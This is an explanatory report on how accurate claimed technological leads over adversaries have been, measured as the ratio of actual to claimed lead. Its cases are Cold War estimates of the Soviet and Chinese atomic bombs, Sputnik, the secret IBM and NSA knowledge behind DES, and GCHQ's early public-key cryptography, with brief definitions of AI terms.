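# How reliable are claims by security vendors, intelligence agencies and AI labs to be ahead of their adversaries?

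## What a claimed lead says and how it can be checked

Governments, companies and research laboratories often say how far they are ahead of an adversary. For example, an intelligence agency might tell a president that a hostile state is five years from having a nuclear bomb, or an AI developer might tell the public that rivals will need a year to match its newest model. In this report, a lead is the time between one party gaining a capability and a named adversary gaining it. People use estimates of a lead to decide how fast to build defences and whether it is safe to wait, so it matters how often the estimates are right.

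One of the best-documented claims of a lead was badly wrong. On 20 September 1948, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the Soviet Union would probably explode its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could do so in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, quotes the CIA memorandum, which went to the Secretary of Defense.

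### Claimed lead, actual lead and the ratio between them

A claimed lead is the lead that a party states or implies at a given date. The CIA's analysts thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, about 57 months after their memorandum, so the United States' claimed lead was about 57 months. The actual lead is the time between the claim and the date when, according to later evidence, the adversary gained the capability. Here it was a little over 11 months. The actual-to-claimed ratio is the actual lead divided by the claimed lead, which in this case is about 0.2. A ratio below 1 means that the speaker overstated the lead, and one above 1 that the speaker understated it.

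Both periods are measured from the date of the claim. The American atomic monopoly lasted just over four years from the first American test in July 1945, but a reader of the memorandum in September 1948 needed to know how much of that time was left.

The median is a safer way to average several ratios than the ordinary mean or the geometric mean. Ratios of 0.2 and 5 are errors of the same size in opposite directions, but their ordinary mean is 2.6, which would make it look as if people habitually understate their leads. Their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, which is sensible because the two errors cancel out. But a single ratio of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, and zeros do occur because people sometimes claim a lead that has already gone.

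### Five things a checkable claim must fix

Nobody can calculate a ratio for a claim unless it specifies the capability, the adversary, the event that counts as catching up, the date of the claim, and the speaker's confidence. The guide *'Operationalizable' questions* quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test for forecasting questions, which is whether a clairvoyant could give a definite answer. One of Tetlock's examples of a question that does not easily pass is whether an AI will show "a goal not supplied by its human creators". Everyday words can also be too vague. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that needed an arbiter five years later, partly because the two sides had never agreed on what counted as a "restaurant".

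The length of a claimed lead can depend on how the capability is defined, as it did with the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 the United States exploded a two-stage device, in which an atomic bomb sets off a separate stage of fusion fuel. In August 1953 the Soviet premier hinted at a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and a test followed four days later. According to *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* in *Invention & Technology*, American physicists worked out from the debris that it was a single-stage device, in effect a boosted atomic bomb, of a type they regarded as a dead end. The first Soviet two-stage bomb came in November 1955. The American lead was therefore under a year if the 1953 device counts as a hydrogen bomb, and about three years if it doesn't. Better spying would not have settled which figure is right, because that depends on the definition.

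The length of a lead depends on which adversaries are counted, because a lead over all of them ends when the fastest one catches up. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that other countries were about five years from having the atomic bomb, and according to Gordin their list included France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as well as Russia. If five rivals each have a one-in-five chance of catching up within a year, independently of one another, the lead over any one of them has an 80% chance of lasting the year, but the lead over all five has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). "We are a year ahead of our main competitor" is therefore a weaker claim than "nobody else will have this for a year", though a listener may take it to mean the same thing.

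The length of a lead also depends on which event marks its end. Gordin calls this the problem of specification. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing the fuel, testing a device, holding a stockpile, or being able to hit an American city. Most people who made estimates in the 1940s were vague about which they meant. After the news of its test broke, the Soviet government claimed to have known the secret by November 1947 and to have had the weapon at its disposal. *Grave Doubts Held*, a press report from September 1949, describes this claim and says well-informed people in Washington thought it unlikely without a test. By the Soviet account, the American lead had ended ten months before the CIA wrote its memorandum. Choosing a later event would make the CIA's estimate look better. In a collection of declassified documents for the National Security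 Archive, a research institute in Washington, Burr (2009) notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. Measured against quantity production, the estimate of mid-1953 looks excellent, with a ratio close to 1. But the memorandum named a first test explosion, so 0.2 is the right score.

A claim that gives no date can be pushed back as time passes. Gordin observes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, by which time it meant five years from whenever they were speaking. The CIA made the opposite mistake and kept its estimate at mid-1953 even as that date drew closer. Donald Steury, the agency's historian, found the same projection in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test (*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, 2005). The claimed lead was 46 months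 and the actual lead was five days, so the ratio of actual to claimed lead was about 0.004. Burr found that on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, CIA analysts again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, which makes the ratio zero.

Confidence is the item speakers most often leave out, and omitting it lets them back away from a claim later. In the summer of 1948 the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable one. After the test the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", as Burr records. The error was about ten months measured from mid-1950 and nearly four years measured from mid-1953. The earlier date, which Hillenkoetter relied on, is the more damaging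 one, because the test came before the agency had thought it even remotely possible. A forecaster whose central guess is wrong may just be unlucky, but when the outcome falls outside the whole stated range, the range was probably too narrow.

Words such as "probable" convey odds, but not reliably. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, urged intelligence analysts to use a few key expressions consistently and without ambiguity. In 1951, a CIA estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", which Kent took to mean odds of about 65%. His colleagues on the board that produced such estimates gave figures from 20% to 80%, according to an account reproduced in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018). A later survey by David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement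 on other terms. So "the most probable date" is clearer than most such phrases. But the analysts could have meant either the single most likely date or the date by which the chance reached one half, and these can be far apart for a project that might drag on for many years.

The CIA's estimate was badly wrong, but it could be checked, unlike a remark made a few weeks after the Soviet test. *Atomic War Precautions in U.S.A.* (1949), in the *Grey River Argus*, quoted a Mr Johnson, evidently Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, as saying that the United States still held the lead in atomic weapons, "not enough of a lead to grow complacent", but enough to be decisive at the present pace. The adversary and the date are clear, but Johnson named no event that would end the lead and no length of time, and "atomic weapons" might refer to their number, power or design. No later discovery could therefore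 have shown the remark to be false.

### Leads in score, and some terms from software and AI

Johnson may well have meant a lead in score rather than in time. A lead in score is the distance between two parties on some scale at one moment, such as bombs in the stockpile, megatons of yield or points on a test. By August 1953, the most powerful American device had yielded 10.4 megatons and the most powerful Soviet one 0.4, a factor of 26. The Soviet Union had its own two-stage bomb 27 months later. Nobody could have worked out the 27 months from the factor of 26 without knowing how fast Soviet designers were progressing. Claims about AI models have the same problem, since converting test scores into months requires assumptions about the pace of progress.

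Many current claims concern software and AI, and a few terms from those fields help establish who the adversary is and what counts as catching up. A zero-day is a software flaw for which nobody has published a fix. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's interface, if at all, while anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Releasing an open-weight model that matches the leader's therefore ends the lead over everyone with the hardware to run it. Distillation means training one AI model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, which can let a rival narrow the gap without repeating all of the leader's work. The defenders' window is the time defenders have to prepare before adversaries gain a capability the leader already has, and it is the relevant measure when the leader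 wants to use its head start for protection.

### Why the record is hard to score

Even for a well-made claim, the final ratio can't be calculated while the lead is still running. Suppose that several laboratories each claim a two-year lead. After one year, any lead that has already ended lasted less than half as long as claimed. An average over those cases alone would be below 0.5 even if most of the laboratories were right, because the leads that will last two years are still running. A lead that is still running should therefore be recorded as a minimum, so six months into a claimed two years, the ratio is at least 0.25. Long-range forecasts in general have this problem. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) note the slow feedback on accuracy in their own field and propose to supplement it by testing how well forecasters predict one another's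 judgments. Such tests might help to identify careful forecasters early, but they cannot establish when an adversary caught up.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. When an adversary catches up quietly, the leader finds out late, so the measured lead is too long and the claim looks better than it was. The Soviet leadership wanted to hide its 1949 test, and Burr thinks it did not know that the United States had any means of detecting one. On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive debris on a paper filter. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events had caused the other 111. The network had been running routinely only since that spring, and Invention & Technology judges that the technique would have been beyond the state of the art two years earlier. Without the filters, Washington might have kept expecting the first Soviet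 bomb in 1953, and anyone checking that estimate would have had no reason to mark it wrong. A rival that holds a capable AI model back from release creates the same problem.

The cases that reach the history books are also not a fair sample, because failures get more attention than successes. American officials announced the Chinese nuclear test of 1964 a few weeks before it happened, but Gordin mentions this in only one clause, at the end of an essay about the failure of 1949. That is reasonable in an essay, but a success rate calculated from such accounts would be unreliable. The CIA office behind the 1948 estimate also held consistently, against the mood of the time, that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. According to Steury, later research vindicated that judgment, but the agency still abolished the office in 1950. The foremost specific complaint was that it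 had missed the Soviet bomb.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to reliably tell an accurate forecaster from a lucky one. A hundred well-specified claims of a lead would be hard to find in nuclear intelligence or cryptography. Counting every repetition of a claim adds little, because the CIA's successive estimates all concerned one adversary and one event, and a single surprise proved them all wrong. A better safeguard is to choose the claims before checking how they turned out, for instance by taking every claim one office made over a fixed period. Without such a sample, a few famous cases can show how an estimate goes wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

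### What each error costs

Neither of the two errors is harmless. Overstating a lead encourages people to put things off. When the CIA circulated its estimate of December 1947, one agency's director of intelligence objected that such an optimistic finding would give readers a false sense of security, according to Doyle Northrup and Rock, two veterans of the detection programme. A research board then cut the Air Force's $30 million request for the programme to $12 million, and later to $6 million. The estimate doesn't fully explain these cuts, since the board made them at least partly because it doubted that listening for distant explosions would work. By 16 September 1949, two weeks after the plane landed in Alaska with Soviet debris on its filter, officials had approved a further cut.

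Understating a lead costs money and feeds arms races. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap", a Soviet advantage in long-range missiles, which became a major issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. The Kennedy administration later said that the gap had never really existed, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Need to Know* reported at the time. The same article concluded that some major American policies of the previous ten years had been safety-first measures based on inadequate information. ACDIS's *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy, 1940-1964* blames military analysts for presenting American nuclear dominance as bomber and missile gaps, until photographs from U-2 spy planes disproved them. Comparing a claimed deficit with an actual lead gives no meaningful ratio, but it clearly shows that the claim was too pessimistic.

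The first error can also lead to the second. In early October 1949, less than two weeks after President Truman announced the Soviet test, US Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could already deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States. Burr finds that this judgment had little to do with the actual Soviet arsenal. The loss of the atomic monopoly also helped prompt NSC 68, an interagency report that called for massive military spending the following spring. By then Truman had ordered work on the hydrogen bomb.

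## Estimating a rival's unseen programme: the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1949

Nearly all of the many American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, including the CIA's date of mid-1953, were too late. The forecasters could not observe the Soviet programme, so they inferred its progress from what they knew about their own bomb, Soviet industry and the world's uranium.

### How the forecasters arrived at a date

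Steury shows that CIA analysts based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first American bombs in about three and a half years. In a report of 1 June 1947, they judged that the Soviet Union had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942. The American project took another 31 months to reach its first test. Adding the same interval to June 1947 gave January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four months before that. January 1950 would have been an excellent best guess, with a ratio of almost 0.9, but the analysts offered it only as a worst case because they doubted that the Soviet Union could keep up the American pace.

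Much of that doubt came from American companies. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes how General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, began asking them about Soviet industry in May 1945. An official at DuPont, the chemical firm that had built the plutonium works at Hanford, drew on its experience with an ammonia plant in Moscow and told Groves that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". On 1 June DuPont's president told a government committee that a works like Hanford would take them at least four or five years, even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive estimated ten years or more for a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so it did not depend on a diffusion plant. DuPont's estimate of four or five years for the plutonium works was close to the time the whole Soviet project took.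 By November Groves was telling the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years.

Groves also had a secret reason for confidence. According to Gordin, an Anglo-American trust under Groves's control held 97% of the world's known uranium. Most people thought the metal was rare, but few had looked for it, because its main industrial use before the war had been as a yellow pigment. A uranium shortage did slow the Soviet project. Steury notes that the best American ore was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1% or 2%. But by 1946 Soviet miners were working usable deposits in the Urals, and Western analysts had no direct evidence that these existed.

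Agents might have corrected such assumptions, but Gordin says the United States had none inside the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute back in. The Soviet authorities arrested almost all of them immediately and shot them. The Americans distrusted the few who did report because they might have changed sides.

### The forecasts and their ratios

The table compares the main forecasts with the date of the Soviet test, 29 August 1949. Most come from Gordin, but the CIA's 1946 forecast comes from Steury and the 1949 interagency forecast from Burr. Where a forecaster gave a range, the ratio is also a range.

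| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Actual lead | Actual-to-claimed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 47 months | 0.39 to 0.56 |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves | 5 to 20 years | 47 months | 0.19 to 0.78 |
| 18 October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | 6 years | 46 months | 0.64 |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 | 45 months | 0.19 to 0.25 |
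| 10 December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | Perhaps 2 years | 45 months | 1.9 |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 5 years | About 38 months | About 0.6 |
| 18 April 1946 | Vandenberg | Probably no more than 5 years | 40 months | 0.67 |
| 31 October 1946 | CIA | 1950 to 1953 | 34 months | 0.40 to 0.89 |
| 14 April 1948 | Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | Not "for a long time to come" | 16 months | None possible |
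| 1 May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | At least 4 years | 16 months | 0.33 at most |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1953 most probable | 14 months | 0.23 |
| 13 July 1949 | US intelligence agencies jointly | Mid-1953 most probable | 1.5 months | 0.03 |

Only Senator Vandenberg's first guess was too short, and within five months he had replaced it with the more usual five years. Someone who crudely assumed in August 1945 that the Soviet Union would need as long as the United States had needed would have predicted early 1949, which was about half a year too soon but closer than any of these forecasts. A little of that accuracy would have been luck, since Soviet physicists had started work during the war, but it shows how much accuracy the forecasters lost by adjusting for Soviet backwardness.

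The forecasts also got worse over time. In 1945 and 1946 Szilard, Vandenberg, and Bethe and Seitz all pointed to 1951. By 1948 Compton was saying 1952 at the earliest and that even 1970 would not surprise him. The CIA began with a range of 1950 to 1953, told a senator in December 1947 that a bomb before 1951 was almost certainly impossible, and settled on mid-1953 in the summer of 1948. Steury remarks that its projections became "more precise but less accurate". Four years of watching did not bring the estimates closer to the truth because the analysts were relying mostly on their own assumptions.

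Groves's three answers seem inconsistent unless they are read with their conditions, which differed each time. In September 1945 he allowed five years for the industrial problems if the Soviets made a "major effort", and in October he said that everything depended on how "all-out" they went. In November he gave 15 to 20 years, assuming that they would work in complete secrecy. Stalin did go all-out, so Groves had named the right condition at the start but later gave most weight to the wrong one.

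### Secrets, rival services and stolen plans

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates from less informed people were nearer the truth. One explanation is that Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and most commentators did not. Groves, who had also built the Pentagon, thought of the bomb as an industrial problem, whereas many physicists thought the secret was the physics.

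However, the pattern depends heavily on Groves. In 1948 Compton and William Laurence, the journalist who had reported on the Manhattan Project from inside, both said about four years, though Compton knew far more. The physicists' reasoning was also wrong, even though their estimates were right. Gordin points out that the obstacles Groves foresaw were the ones that most delayed the Soviet project. Groves and everyone else failed to allow for Stalin's power to direct a ruined economy towards a single goal, whatever the harm to civilians.

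The common answer of "five years" did further damage because, Gordin argues, it was comforting to hear so many clever people give the same number. But their agreement was weak evidence, because they were not all predicting the same event and their reasons sometimes contradicted one another.

The armed services also disagreed. Gordin says that the Air Force, which would deliver any American atomic bombs, favoured a short timescale, and that the Navy, perhaps fearing that the bomb would make it obsolete, favoured a long one. Gordin gives no figures for either, and the Air Force's official estimate was no earlier than anyone else's. Its intelligence branch concurred in the CIA estimate of July 1948, and the joint estimate of July 1949, which gave the same date of mid-1953, comes from Air Force files. The Air Force's tendency to predict earlier dates is much clearer in the case of China. *The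 United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) reports that in December 1960 the CIA thought China could test a bomb in 1963, while Air Force estimators suggested late 1961. China tested one in October 1964.

None of these American forecasts explicitly allowed for Soviet spying. The Soviet Union had several well-placed agents inside the Manhattan Project, and Burr estimates that they saved it a year or two. According to Steury, CIA analysts still believed in 1950 that it had gained nothing from them. Spying explains only part of the forecasting error. Without it, the first Soviet test might have come between August 1950 and August 1951. Szilard's forecast would then have been nearly right, but the CIA's would still have been about two to three years too late.

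When Hillenkoetter offered Congress the "few months" defence on 17 October 1949, the committee's chairman, Senator Brian McMahon, read out the mid-1953 estimate, and another senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". A third asked how the Soviets could have found the best method without some outside help. Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science. A few months later the British authorities arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos.

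### Could the CIA have done better?

The best evidence that the error was avoidable comes from reports of calcium production in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld reported that a plant there had begun making half a tonne of distilled metallic calcium a day. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure could be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and Steury says nothing outside the nuclear industry could have needed so much of it. In mid-1947 a source supplied shipping papers showing three rail cars of it bound for a Soviet uranium plant near Moscow. Wartime aerial photographs supported the production figures, and the CIA tested samples and found them suitable for extracting uranium.

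Analysts calculated from the Soviet Union's calcium purchases that it could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. They also believed, based on pre-war geological surveys, that it had about 2,700 tons of uranium oxide in stock and in the ground, which would have lasted less than four years at that rate. Either one of these figures was wrong or the Soviets were buying calcium they could not use. The analysts kept their estimate of the reserves. They acknowledged that the calcium suggested two large plutonium reactors, but said that the known reserves could not support such a project and concluded that the programme was going badly.

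In July 1948 the CIA told President Truman that its earlier figures for Soviet uranium had been too low. It raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviet Union could have by 1955, but left the date of the first one at mid-1953, even though a shortage of uranium had been a main reason for expecting a late bomb. The CIA did have some other evidence for delay, reporting in the same memorandum that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

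Explanations for this vary. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that the analysts, who were mostly scientists, may have been unused to "softer" information from covert sources, although shipping weights and laboratory samples are hard evidence. Lack of attention may have mattered more, as the office responsible wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. In a later book, summarised by Jackson in *Book Review Roundtable*, Houghton points to organisation, arguing that nuclear intelligence on Germany had worked well under Groves's central control, which the effort against the Soviet Union lacked.

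No analyst could have predicted the date of August 1949 from the evidence available. The CIA knew that the Soviet Union could make heavy water on a large scale, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*, but not that it had chosen a graphite reactor, rather than a heavy-water one, to make its plutonium. A much better estimate was still possible. In July 1948 the British forecast a bomb by January 1951, even though they assumed the same shortage of uranium, and their estimate scores about 0.45. Analysts who had believed the calcium evidence and applied the American timetable would have arrived at about 1950.

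### Sputnik and the first Chinese bomb

American intelligence did much better with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so before the end of that year. Counting to the start of 1958, the ratio of actual to predicted time for the first estimate is about 0.9. The launch shocked the public, but President Eisenhower had expected something like it for years.

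Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, but the dates they quote are clear enough. Predicting the satellite was also easier than predicting the atomic bomb, for which the Soviet government had announced no date. In 1955 it had announced that it would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme running from July 1957 to December 1958, so analysts knew the goal and roughly the deadline, and only had to judge whether the Soviets could meet it.

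The US forecast of China's nuclear test on 16 October 1964 looks like an even clearer success. John McCone, the CIA's director, recorded in *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) that in mid-September he told the heads of eight Western European governments to expect a test within 30 to 60 days. It came about 30 days later. NZPA-Reuter's *Chinese A-Blast Expected Soon* reported that Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly warned on 29 September that China might explode a device "in the near future".

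A few weeks before McCone's warning, the formal estimate had been wrong. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, described new photographs of a test site at Lop Nur that could be ready in about two months. But analysts knew of only one Chinese reactor making plutonium, and calculated that it could not supply a bomb before mid-1965. They admitted that preparing a site so far ahead of a device was "incongruous", but still concluded that the test would probably come after the end of the year. They repeated the Bitterfeld mistake of giving a calculated shortage of material more weight than direct evidence of progress.

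Then the device turned out to contain no plutonium. Burr and Richelson quote Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, expressing surprise that it apparently used uranium-235. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963) had said that China could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and more probably not until 1968 or 1969. It gave late 1964 or 1965 as the likely date of a first test, which was about right, but it based that date on a plutonium bomb. The September forecast was still correct because spy planes and satellites could photograph the test site, where the last few weeks of preparation were hard to hide. The United States had no comparable surveillance over Kazakhstan in 1949.

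### Why a good general record is weak evidence about a secret programme

Intelligence analysts can be accurate across large numbers of forecasts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts, and outside experts then judged what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. They were also well calibrated, so events they gave a 75% chance, for example, happened about 75% of the time. When they erred, they were too cautious, especially on harder and more important questions.

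The sample leaves out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, because their outcomes were ambiguous, and all forecasts worded too vaguely to be given a number. To check whether these exclusions made the analysts look more accurate than they were, Mandel and Barnes used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome. A perfect score is zero, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The analysts scored 0.074, and no worse than 0.097 when either excluded group was added back at neutral values. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words.

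Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the reverse in a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 judgments. Statements to which they gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time. These were quick, intuitive answers, whereas the Canadian forecasts came from specialists whose managers reviewed each one. Review and personal accountability may explain much of the difference. But several agencies had also reviewed the American estimates of the 1940s, so review does not guarantee accuracy.

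The Canadian result is probably sound, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of secret weapons programmes. Most of the forecasts looked less than a year ahead, and over such short periods it is usually correct to predict that an event won't happen yet. Suppose an analyst had predicted every six months from August 1945 that the Soviet Union would not test a bomb in the next six months. By the end of August 1949, seven of the eight forecasts would have been right (88%), but the eighth would have missed the first Soviet test, the only event that mattered. Monthly forecasts would have been right 98% of the time.

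A large sample also hides a small cluster of bad errors. If the Canadian analysts had made ten more forecasts with complete certainty and been wrong every time, their Brier score would have risen only from 0.074 to 0.080. Forecasts about one secret programme tend to fail together because they share assumptions. Analysts also get little chance to learn from these forecasts, since the first clear result may be the bomb test itself.

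Forecasters can improve when they find out whether they were right. Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, from 1957 to 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons, and found nearly 80% of them correct. The data in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* show that when analysts in 1957 and 1958 were certain that a country was or would be seeking the bomb, they were right in 6 cases out of 14. From 1960 they were right in 29 out of 31. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures, which were plentiful because analysts had dozens of countries to assess. Analysts in the 1940s had only one rival to assess and no earlier case to learn from.

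Miller's assessments concern intentions, and the early mistakes were mostly false alarms about countries that never tried to build a bomb. Mistakes about a programme's progress tend to be underestimates. Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes with what later became known, and found the American and British ones correct well over 90% of the time. But since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. By this count, when American and British agencies were wrong about a nuclear rival, they usually underestimated its progress and so overstated their lead.

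## Secret knowledge in cryptography and how the lead shrank

Some secret leads are real and last for many years. By 1974 a team at IBM knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and outside researchers did not publish it until 1990. The team kept the technique secret after talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Nobody boasted of this lead while it lasted, so there is no claim to assess. People later put figures on the NSA's lead, but outsiders had almost no way to check them.

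### Differential cryptanalysis and the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s the US National Bureau of Standards asked the public for a cipher that civilians could use. According to *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000), the NSA was reluctant to design one because people who worked on cracking it might learn how to crack the agency's other ciphers. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES uses a secret 56-bit key to scramble text in 64-bit blocks over sixteen rounds. Each round mixes the data with some of the key and then replaces small groups of bits according to eight fixed tables.

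Suppose an attacker knows some messages and their encrypted forms but not the key. The attacker can't feasibly trace one message through the sixteen rounds, because unknown key bits enter at every table. Differential cryptanalysis avoids this problem by following pairs of messages. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of IBM's designers, describes the method roughly as follows.

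1. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way, and follows only the difference between them. Both messages meet the same key bits, so the key cancels out of the difference.
2. The tables do not treat all differences evenly. For one input difference, only eight of the 16 possible output differences can occur, and one of those occurs for eight of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. A guess at that output is right a quarter of the time.
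3. The attacker chains such guesses together from round to round. The chance that they all hold is roughly the product of the separate chances, which is tiny, so the attacker needs a vast number of pairs.
4. If a pair comes out of the last round with the predicted difference, the whole chain of guesses was probably right, and the attacker can deduce parts of the key.

IBM's designers defended DES by making the chance in step 3 as small as they could. They chose tables in which no output difference occurs for more than eight of the 32 pairs, and connected them so that a difference would spread through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. Over twelve rounds, the difference would pass through about 19 tables, with a chance of at most about (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion. The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later found an attack on the full cipher that needed about 1.6 ×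 10¹⁴ chosen messages. That is about 1/450 of the number of possible keys, but the target's own machine would have to encrypt all of the messages, so Coppersmith considers the attack infeasible.

The designers published the cipher but not their reasons. Coppersmith writes that explaining the design would have revealed the method and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries. Some of the ideas became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer attacked a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES at a conference in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir's papers followed soon after. The lead over the open literature was about 16 years.

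Coppersmith had a stake in this account. Many people had taken the silence as a sign of a hidden weakness in DES, and his article set out to dispel that suspicion. But the cipher supports his account. Its tables had been public since the 1970s, and outsiders had already worked out several of the design rules from them.

It is less clear whose lead this was. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier's *The Legacy of DES* credits the NSA with improving the design and concludes that the agency was two decades ahead in the 1970s. That estimate fits the date when Coppersmith explained the design, 1994, but outsiders already had the method by 1990. Coppersmith also credits IBM's team and describes the NSA as an adviser. If that is right, the NSA's lead over one commercial team had ended by 1974, and everyone else took another 16 years partly because that team agreed to say nothing. The publication dates also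 don't show when Soviet codebreakers learned the method, though the secrecy was aimed at foreign countries.

The secret knowledge had gaps too. Eighteen years after the government proposed DES as a standard, Mitsuru Matsui discovered linear cryptanalysis, which needed only about a sixteenth as many messages as the differential attack. Landau thinks it was new. IBM's rules did exclude tables that were too close to linear, so the designers had seen the general danger, but they protected DES less well against this attack than against the differential one. Perhaps the NSA knew the method and let the weakness stand. Outsiders couldn't distinguish that from not knowing. Neither method broke DES in practice. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a $250,000 machine that decrypted a message in 56 hours by trying keys.

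### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, secretly invented public-key cryptography. In older systems, the sender and receiver had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages. With public-key cryptography, each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another private for decrypting them, so strangers can write to each other securely. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that this was possible. Clifford Cocks found a practical system in 1973, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

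Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography and a method of key agreement in 1976. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA, essentially the system Cocks had found. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997.

Belief in the secret agencies' lead nearly put people off studying cryptography. Hellman recalled colleagues telling him it was a waste of time because the NSA had a massive budget and would already have found anything worth finding, according to *Cryptographers Warn About Security Dangers in the Cloud at RSA* (Waters, 2010). The colleagues were partly right, since an allied agency had made the same discoveries first. But it was only a few years ahead, and businesses adopted the versions that Hellman and others published.

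### Signs of a smaller lead

The NSA's published designs offer some evidence of what it knew and what it did not. SHA is a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint and is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. The NSA designed it, and the government published it in 1993. A corrected version, SHA-1, replaced it in 1995 because the NSA had found a flaw, which it did not explain. Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack on the original version in 1998. Schneier, who dates the open discovery to 1999, puts the NSA's lead at four years. The correction helped outsiders by showing them that there was a flaw and letting them compare the two versions. In 2004 researchers found weaknesses in SHA-1 too, and Schneier believed that the NSA had not known about them.

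The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting the authorities recover the key. Blaze (2008), in *How far is the NSA ahead of the public crypto community?*, cites the chip's protocol weaknesses and the early problems with SHA as signs that the NSA's tools might not be much better than everyone else's. Blaze had himself shown in 1994 that users could keep the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access.

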